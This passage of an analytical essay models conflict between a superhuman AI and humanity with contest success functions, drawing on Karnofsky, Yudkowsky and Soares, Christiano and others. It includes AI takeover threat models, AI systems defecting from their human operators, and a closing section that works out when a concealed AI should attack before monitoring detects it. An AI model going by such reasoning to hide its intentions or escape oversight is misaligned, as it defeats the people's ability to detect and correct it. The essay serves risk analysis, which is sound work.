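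More battles of the same kind would not solve the problem of extrapolation. Armies copy successful weapons and tactics from one another, which limits how much they can differ. Because they all consist of people, they also differ much more in training, organization and experience than in average intelligence. Average intelligence therefore hardly varies in the data, so a regression cannot reliably estimate its effect.

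## What each choice predicts about superhuman AI

Suppose side A is a superhuman AI and side B is everyone who opposes it. The table shows A's chance of winning without its advantage in intelligence and then with it. The starting figures differ slightly because the rows come from different models.

| A's advantage | R = 1/10 | R = 1 | R = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort multiplier of 10 | 9% → 50% | 50% → 91% | 91% → 99% |
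| Effort multiplier of 100 | 9% → 91% | 50% → 99% | 91% → 99.9% |
| Some ideas above B's ceiling | 9% → 67% | 50% → 82% | 91% → 97% |
| No noise of its own, same median output | 10% → 4% | 50% → 50% | 90% → 96% |
| No errors, where errors only do harm | 8% → 17% | 50% → 100% | 92% → 100% |
| Exponent m raised from 1 to 3 | 9% → 0.1% | 50% → 50% | 91% → 99.9% |
| Sees B's plan without B expecting it | 5% → 32% | 50% → 100% | 95% → 100% |

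In the third row, A makes 20 tries, each with a 5% chance of an idea better than anything B can produce, and B makes 200, 20 or 2 ordinary tries. The last row gives A's share of the fronts, not its chance of winning a war.

If A has ten times its rivals' resources, it wins at least 96% of the time in every row, but if it has a tenth of their resources, its chance of winning ranges from 0.1% to 91% across rows. Where intelligence enters the function therefore matters most for an AI that starts with few resources, such as one that has just escaped its developers' control.

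A multiplier of 10 moves A one column to the right, and better allocation also helps an AI with few resources. A higher exponent removes the upsets that such an AI depends on, so it helps A only when A is ahead. Reducing noise has the same effect if the noise can help A as well as harm it.

The sizes in the table are illustrative. An AI that is only twice as effective as its rivals but has a tenth of their resources loses 83% of the time.

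### The entry in formal models

Researchers who model conflict over AI mostly treat capability as effort or as a multiplier on effort. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) study companies that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A company's performance is its compute raised to the power β, times a productivity factor, and its chance of winning is its share of all companies' total performance.

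The function therefore has m = 1 in performance but an exponent of β in compute. β is 0.5 in one of their main illustrations. The productivity factor is a weight outside that exponent, so a company that is ten times as productive can match a rival with a hundred times its compute. If better researchers instead made each unit of compute count as ten, they would offset only a tenfold deficit in compute. At R = 1/10, the company with better researchers has a 76% chance of winning under the first assumption and a 50% chance under the second.

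This affects the paper's policy advice. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to one company can make a disaster as unlikely as we like, because the company gets so far ahead that it can concentrate on safety. A smaller subsidy can raise the risk. The size of the subsidy needed depends on the exponent β. With equal productivity, a company needs 81 times its rival's performance compute to have a 90% chance of winning at β = 0.5, but only 9 times at β = 1.

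Another of their results is that, when the companies are identical, a higher price of compute improves safety only if performance scales faster with compute than safety does. This result should be less sensitive to the contest success function, because identical companies have equal chances of winning whatever the exponent.

*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) models a struggle between a movement to stop AI from replacing people and a movement for unrestricted AI. The second movement has s times the strength of the first, and s is inside the exponent, so it is an effort multiplier. A separate "randomness parameter" is the reciprocal of m. If better AI raises s from 1 to 10, the human side's chance in a single battle between two united movements falls from 50% to 9%, but if it only makes the outcome less random, the chance stays at 50%. However,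 "strength" includes money, staff, public support and morale, so s does not separate intelligence from resources.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider two AIs and convert intelligence, compute and material resources into time. The second AI starts later, and the first disables it if it can attack before the second has prepared a defense. Their function is deterministic, so chance enters only through uncertainty about the times. If an attack takes about 30 days, a defense takes 3 days and the second AI starts 15 days later, the first AI succeeds about 0.3% of the time. If an attack takes 6 days, a defense takes 3 days and the second AI starts 60 days later, the first AI almost always succeeds.

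### Changing the entry in a race model

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* gives formulas for its results, so we can change where intelligence enters the model and recalculate. In the model, two states each decide whether to race toward superintelligence or pause. Racing adds the equivalent of 0.15 units to a state's capability, but if that state wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that hurts both states. If both make the same choice, the frontrunner's chance of winning is a logistic function of the capability gap divided by technological uncertainty, σ.

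The paper's main conclusion is that a mutual pause serves both states' interests if they think a catastrophe would be costly enough. The next table shows how costly it would have to be, as a multiple of the value of winning safely, assuming the loser gets nothing. "Any" means the state prefers to keep a mutual pause even if a catastrophe costs it nothing beyond the lost prize.

| Case | Frontrunner's chance | Cost at which frontrunner keeps the pause | Cost at which laggard keeps the pause |
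|---|---|---|---|
| Gap 0.1, σ = 0.2 | 62% | 0.33 | 1.19 |
| Gap doubled to 0.2 | 73% | Any | 1.57 |
| σ halved to 0.1 | 73% | 0.39 | 2.79 |

Doubling the gap and halving the uncertainty give the frontrunner the same chance of winning, but they affect the pause differently. A larger gap makes the frontrunner secure enough to pause at any cost. Lower uncertainty also makes the boost from racing more decisive, so the laggard is much more tempted to break the pause. So if advanced AI makes technology races more predictable, a pause is harder to sustain than if AI only increases the frontrunner's advantage.

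If we measure the gap as the difference between the logarithms of the two states' capabilities, we get the ratio form with exponent m = 1/σ. The paper's σ values of 0.2 and 0.1 then correspond to exponents of 5 and 10, far above the 0.55 to 1.25 that researchers have found for compute in games. At m = 1, with the boost still at 0.15, racing makes a state 16% more capable and multiplies its odds of winning by only 1.16. Neither state would then race, whatever its rival did, because a 15% risk of ruining the prize outweighs such a small gain.

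However, the difference between racing and pausing is probably larger than a 16% boost. If racing makes a state ten times as capable, two equal states at m = 1 keep a mutual pause only if the loss from a catastrophe is at least twice the value of winning. In the original model, with σ at 0.1, the threshold is 1.6 times. The case for a moratorium therefore depends on how much racing increases capability and how decisive capability is, and nobody has measured either well.

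### Karnofsky on the number of copies

Most arguments about the power of AI contain no formula, but they usually imply where intelligence would enter one. Holden Karnofsky's is the easiest to translate. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, he argues that AI could overpower humanity without being any smarter than people. Training a model takes far more compute than running it, so he estimates that the hardware used to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equivalent to 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

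This argument assumes each copy is as intelligent as a person, so the multiplier is 1 and the copies enter as effort. At m = 1, AIs outnumbered ten or twenty to one have a 5–9% chance of winning. Karnofsky's argument therefore depends on the number of copies growing. He expects it to, since the AIs can earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the hardware they have. Tens or hundreds of billions of copies came up in a later 80,000 Hours interview with him. Eighty billion copies against eight billion people would give the AIs a 91% chance, as shown in the right-hand column.

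Fewer copies may be needed if each one runs faster. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects the computing clusters of about 2027 to be able to run millions of copies of a powerful model at 10 to 100 times human speed. At those speeds, five million copies would do as much thinking as 50 to 500 million people. Amodei adds that waiting for the physical world to respond may slow the copies down.

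The main weakness in counting copies is that thinking is only one ingredient of effort. Suppose effort is the square root of the product of thinking and physical resources. With physical resources fixed, a hundredfold increase in thinking then gives only a tenfold increase in effort, and an AI with no physical resources has no effort at all. People could also unplug the servers. Karnofsky replies that the AIs could recruit human allies, rent property through them and hide what they are doing on company servers.

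Another objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so no single system can overpower the rest. Karnofsky answers that this balance of power fails if the AIs coordinate against people. If there are as many AI workers as human ones and all the AIs act together, they have an even chance of winning. If half of them side with the humans, R falls to 1/3 and the chance falls to 25%.

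Defections have the opposite effect. Suppose A has 10 units of resources against B's 100, but AI systems operate 40 of B's units and switch to A's side when the conflict starts. The balance is then 50 against 60, and A's chance of winning rises from 9% to 45%. Counting each side's resources before a conflict may therefore be misleading if AI already runs many of them.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on unseen moves

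Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect superhuman AI to be far more dangerous than an equal number of people. In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they explain superior intelligence as the ability to win from a worse starting position. Their example is the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who would probably beat most people even after giving up a rook. This break-even handicap fits an effort multiplier. But a rook is only 5 of each side's 39 points of material, so overcoming the handicap requires a multiplier of about 1.15.

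Their main argument is that the best move a superintelligence finds may be stronger than the strongest move its opponents can see. This requires the stronger model of ideas above a ceiling, in which B cannot protect itself by hiring more people of the same ability.

They also describe relative efficiency. A player is efficient relative to you if its choices may be imperfect but you can't predict how they will fall short. For instance, advanced aliens could not count the hydrogen atoms in the Sun exactly, but we should not expect to know whether their estimate was too high or too low. If A is efficient relative to B in a contest, B knows of no habits of A's that it can exploit.

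Relative efficiency alone does not make A win. Stockfish is surely efficient relative to titotal, an amateur rated 1100 who could not have suggested better moves, yet it lost nine of their ten games when it played without its queen. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument therefore requires the unseen moves to be powerful enough to overcome any shortage of resources the AI starts with.

AISafety.info makes a similar argument and says that comparisons with a chess champion matter only if there is a large and complex space of strategies to search. It considers the real world easily complex enough, and lists hacking, persuasion, new weapons and combinations of these. There do seem to be many possible plans, but few of them may work for a side with almost no resources.

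The crucial number is q, the chance that a single try produces a winning idea beyond B's reach. If q is 0.1% instead of the 5% in the opening table, twenty tries give A only a 2% chance of at least one such idea, while a thousand give it 63%. Large numbers of copies would help most when q is this low, provided the copies don't all think of the same things.

Some evidence suggests that AI can find what people have missed. *AI is not normal technology* cites protein structure prediction, where people had plateaued at about 40% accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%, and an OpenAI model's disproof of a central conjecture in discrete geometry. We can't infer q for a conflict from these examples, because in a conflict a plan also has to work against opponents who are trying to stop it.

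### Barak and Edelman on chaos

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman accept that AI may far surpass people at engineering, hacking and much of science, but they doubt it will have a similar advantage in long-term strategy. They argue that, as with weather forecasts, sophisticated methods beat simple ones only up to some horizon, beyond which the world is too chaotic for anyone to predict. On their view, an AI engineer would be much more valuable than an AI chief executive.

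Neither side can remove the noise that comes from chance in the world. In the model with normally distributed noise, an AI with equal resources and a multiplier of 10 wins 90% of the time if only the two sides' own noise matters. It wins 71% of the time if chance in the world has three times the standard deviation of each side's own noise, and 57% if it has ten times. Chance reduces the advantage of resources as well as the advantage of intelligence. In the ten-times case, an AI with a tenth of its rivals' resources and no multiplier would win 43% of the time, up from 10% when only the two sides' own noise matters.

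Taken literally, the model implies that chaos is a poor defense, because it turns the contest into a lottery. But taking over the world may require a long series of successes, and a single failure may be enough to prevent it. If a plan has twenty steps and each works 90% of the time, the plan works about 12% of the time. Barak and Edelman's argument is much stronger for plans of this kind than for a contest that one side must win.

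Barak and Edelman support this claim with the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors scored 1.2 above. If information processing were the key to leadership, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average. However, executives' scores rise with the size of the firm, from 0.4 standard deviations above average in the smallest group. As in the battle data, the range of ability is too narrow for us to infer much about a superhuman leader.

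Perhaps the best reply, from a reader of the essay, is that an AI needs only one long-range plan that works, so the skeptic has to show that every such plan would fail. An AI might also avoid long-range plans by winning a series of short contests in engineering or hacking and revising its strategy after each one. Barak and Edelman answer that people will have short-term AI tools for those contests too.

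### Narayanan and Kapoor on irreducible error

Gains may also be small if people are already close to the best possible performance. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation of joint work with Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan says that people lack computing power in tasks like chess, whereas writing has intrinsic limits and medical research is limited by missing knowledge. He and Kapoor argue that most tasks are not like chess. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

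Suppose they are right that little avoidable error remains, so that 90% of the variance in a contest comes from chance and each side's own errors contribute 5%. If A has ten times B's resources, it gains less than one percentage point by removing all its errors. A gained six points in the table above, where its errors made up half the variance.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* agrees that some error is irreducible but argues there is no reason to expect the limit to be at the human level. Each apparent limit in the past was just the best performance so far. The best possible forecasters might have seemed to be professional pundits in 1980, individual superforecasters in 2010 and teams of superforecasters in 2020.

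The forecasting evidence has changed quickly but has not settled the dispute. *AI is not normal technology* gave a projection that AI would match superforecasters by mid-2027, and the Forecasting Research Institute reported likely parity in July 2026. Parity is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which fails only if AI clearly outperforms the superforecasters. On persuasion, the same essay cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4 was usually more persuasive than human debaters when it could tailor its arguments to the individual. The experiment does not settle the persuasion prediction either, because that prediction is about getting people to act against their own interests, which is harder than winning a debate.

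Even if the irreducible-error argument is entirely correct, it rules out only an advantage in forecasting. An AI that forecasts wars no better than people do could still design better weapons or run its factories more efficiently. Narayanan and Kapoor have a separate argument about those advantages. In a restatement of their thesis, AI as Normal Technology emphasizes the long causal chain between an increase in AI's capabilities and its effects on society. If most links in the chain depend on people and institutions, a large gain in intelligence becomes a small multiplier on effort. This argument is more persuasive when applied to a company selling software to hospitals than to an AI that ignores the rules.

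### Christiano on copying strategies

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) supposes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people could use an analogous strategy to gain a similar amount. Under this assumption, intelligence gives no lasting advantage of its own, and influence is roughly proportional to resources, as in the ratio form with m = 1 and no multiplier.

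Suppose A has a tenth of B's resources and B divides itself into ten groups of A's size. If every group copies A's strategy, all eleven are in the same position and each can expect an eleventh of the influence. B can therefore expect at least ten elevenths, or about 91%, and may do better by combining its groups, as in the General Lotto game.

Christiano explains in the discussion that he means this as a premise for AI safety arguments: if people have capable AI on their side, they should be able to keep most of their influence. He is not claiming that unaided people could copy a superintelligence.

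Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, objects that people may be unable to steal strategies that are too complex or subtle for them to understand. An AI that respects its users' wishes may have to go along with their mistakes, which an AI without that constraint can exploit. If B can reproduce A's strategy only half as effectively, A has a multiplier of 2, which raises its expected share from 9% to 17%. If B cannot reproduce some strategies at all, the ceiling model applies instead. Christiano worries that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because doing so seems wise at the time.

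### When both sides have AI

Christiano, Barak and Edelman all expect people to have AI on their side. In the ratio form, the multipliers then affect the odds only through their ratio, A's divided by B's. If AI makes everyone's effort a hundred times as effective, the odds don't change, whatever resources each side has. If B's tools make B's effort five times as effective, A needs a multiplier of 50 instead of 10 to have an even chance with a tenth of B's resources.

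In the difference form, multiplying both sides' efforts by the same factor makes the contest more lopsided. With the slope of 0.04 used earlier, if AI multiplies efforts of 10 and 20 by ten, the weaker side's chance of winning falls from 40% to 2%.

Equal improvements could also matter in the ratio form if AI raised the exponent by removing blunders on both sides, as greater skill seems to do in chess. AI can also remove what one side gains by outwitting the other. In the Lotto game, a poor A loses everything it gained from surprise if B's AI chooses B's plan well and keeps it secret.

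Speeding up both AIs equally can make a fixed delay between them matter much more. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example with a lag of 15 days, suppose both AIs become ten times as fast, so that an attack takes 3 days instead of 30. If the second AI still starts 15 days later, the first AI now almost always succeeds instead of almost never.

The human in a human–AI team may cause such a delay. According to *AI is not normal technology*, Garry Kasparov argued from 1998 until at least 2017 that a person working with a chess computer could beat the strongest computer alone, but the human had become useless by about 2013. A person who adds nothing does no harm if they let the machine decide, but if they insist on understanding and approving every move, B has less thinking time and perhaps a lower ceiling.

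### How far chess generalizes

Chess has supplied most of the examples of superhuman play, but it gives several very different predictions for other contests, depending on which number we carry over. Stockfish's advantage over titotal came out as odds of 1.3 million to one at equal material, but as a multiplier of only 1.18. These are the implications for an AI with a tenth of its rivals' resources:

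| What we carry over from chess | A's chance at R = 1/10 |
|---|---|
| Odds at equal resources, with m = 1 | 99.999% |
| Effort multiplier of 1.18, with m = 1 | 11% |
| Effort multiplier of 1.18 and m = 84 | Practically 0 |

The fact that AI is far better than us at chess therefore doesn't establish that it could win a different contest from a poor position. We would also need to know the exponent in that contest.

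Chess probably overstates the return to intelligence in some ways. An engine can easily practice millions of games and go back to any position to try another move. Barak and Edelman point out that nobody can do this with a company or a country. Chess also has no weather or unreliable supply lines, and a person playing against an engine isn't allowed to use another engine.

But the fixed rules of chess also protect the weaker player. A player can't invent a new piece, get the opponent's pieces to change sides, or take extra turns by thinking faster. Both players see the whole board, so an engine gains nothing from spying or hiding its forces, each of which can be worth a large multiplier in an allocation game. An engine also starts every game with the same pieces, however well it played the last one, while an AI in the world could carry its gains from one contest into the next.

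Chess may therefore be a good guide to how superior skill feels to the loser, who sees each move and still can't find a defense, but its numbers are a poor guide to other contests. A skill advantage probably counts for less in forecasting than in chess, because missing information limits what skill can do, and for more in hacking, where one overlooked flaw can be enough to break in.

### Moving from one column to the next

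An AI that can accumulate resources doesn't have to fight from R = 1/10. AISafety.info mentions Satoshi Nakamoto, the anonymous inventor of Bitcoin, who made billions without having to prove they were human. An AI might also find profitable trades, and the gains from its better forecasts would compound. Karnofsky thinks most of the growth in AI resources will come from people deploying huge numbers of AIs because it is profitable.

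To go from a tenth of B's resources to ten times as much, A needs a hundredfold gain relative to B. If A's resources double every year relative to B's, A reaches equality after 3.3 years and a tenfold lead after 6.6. Waiting is therefore attractive if nobody notices. Karnofsky compares the AIs to a population before a revolution, which mostly avoids revolting until it sees a real chance of success.

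Waiting is also risky for A, because B may discover its intentions. Suppose B has a 20% chance each year of detecting A and shutting it down, and that m = 1 with no multiplier:

| Years A waits | R when it acts | Chance of winning if it gets that far | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 9% | 9% |
| 3.3 | 1 | 50% | 24% |
| 4.5 | 2.3 | 69% | 25% |
| 6.6 | 10 | 91% | 21% |

A does best to act after about four and a half years, before it has an overwhelming lead. If the yearly chance of detection is 50%, waiting never improves on the 9% chance of winning that A has at the start. Monitoring can therefore stop a poor AI from building up resources, but it may also give the AI a reason to act early.

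A higher exponent makes waiting more valuable. At m = 3, acting immediately gives A a 0.1% chance, while waiting about 4.3 years gives it 34% with the same 20% risk of detection. The change that hurts a poor AI most in the opening table therefore helps one that can grow unnoticed. Intelligence could make A's resources grow faster, its intentions harder to detect or its final attack more effective, and B's own AI could work against all three.
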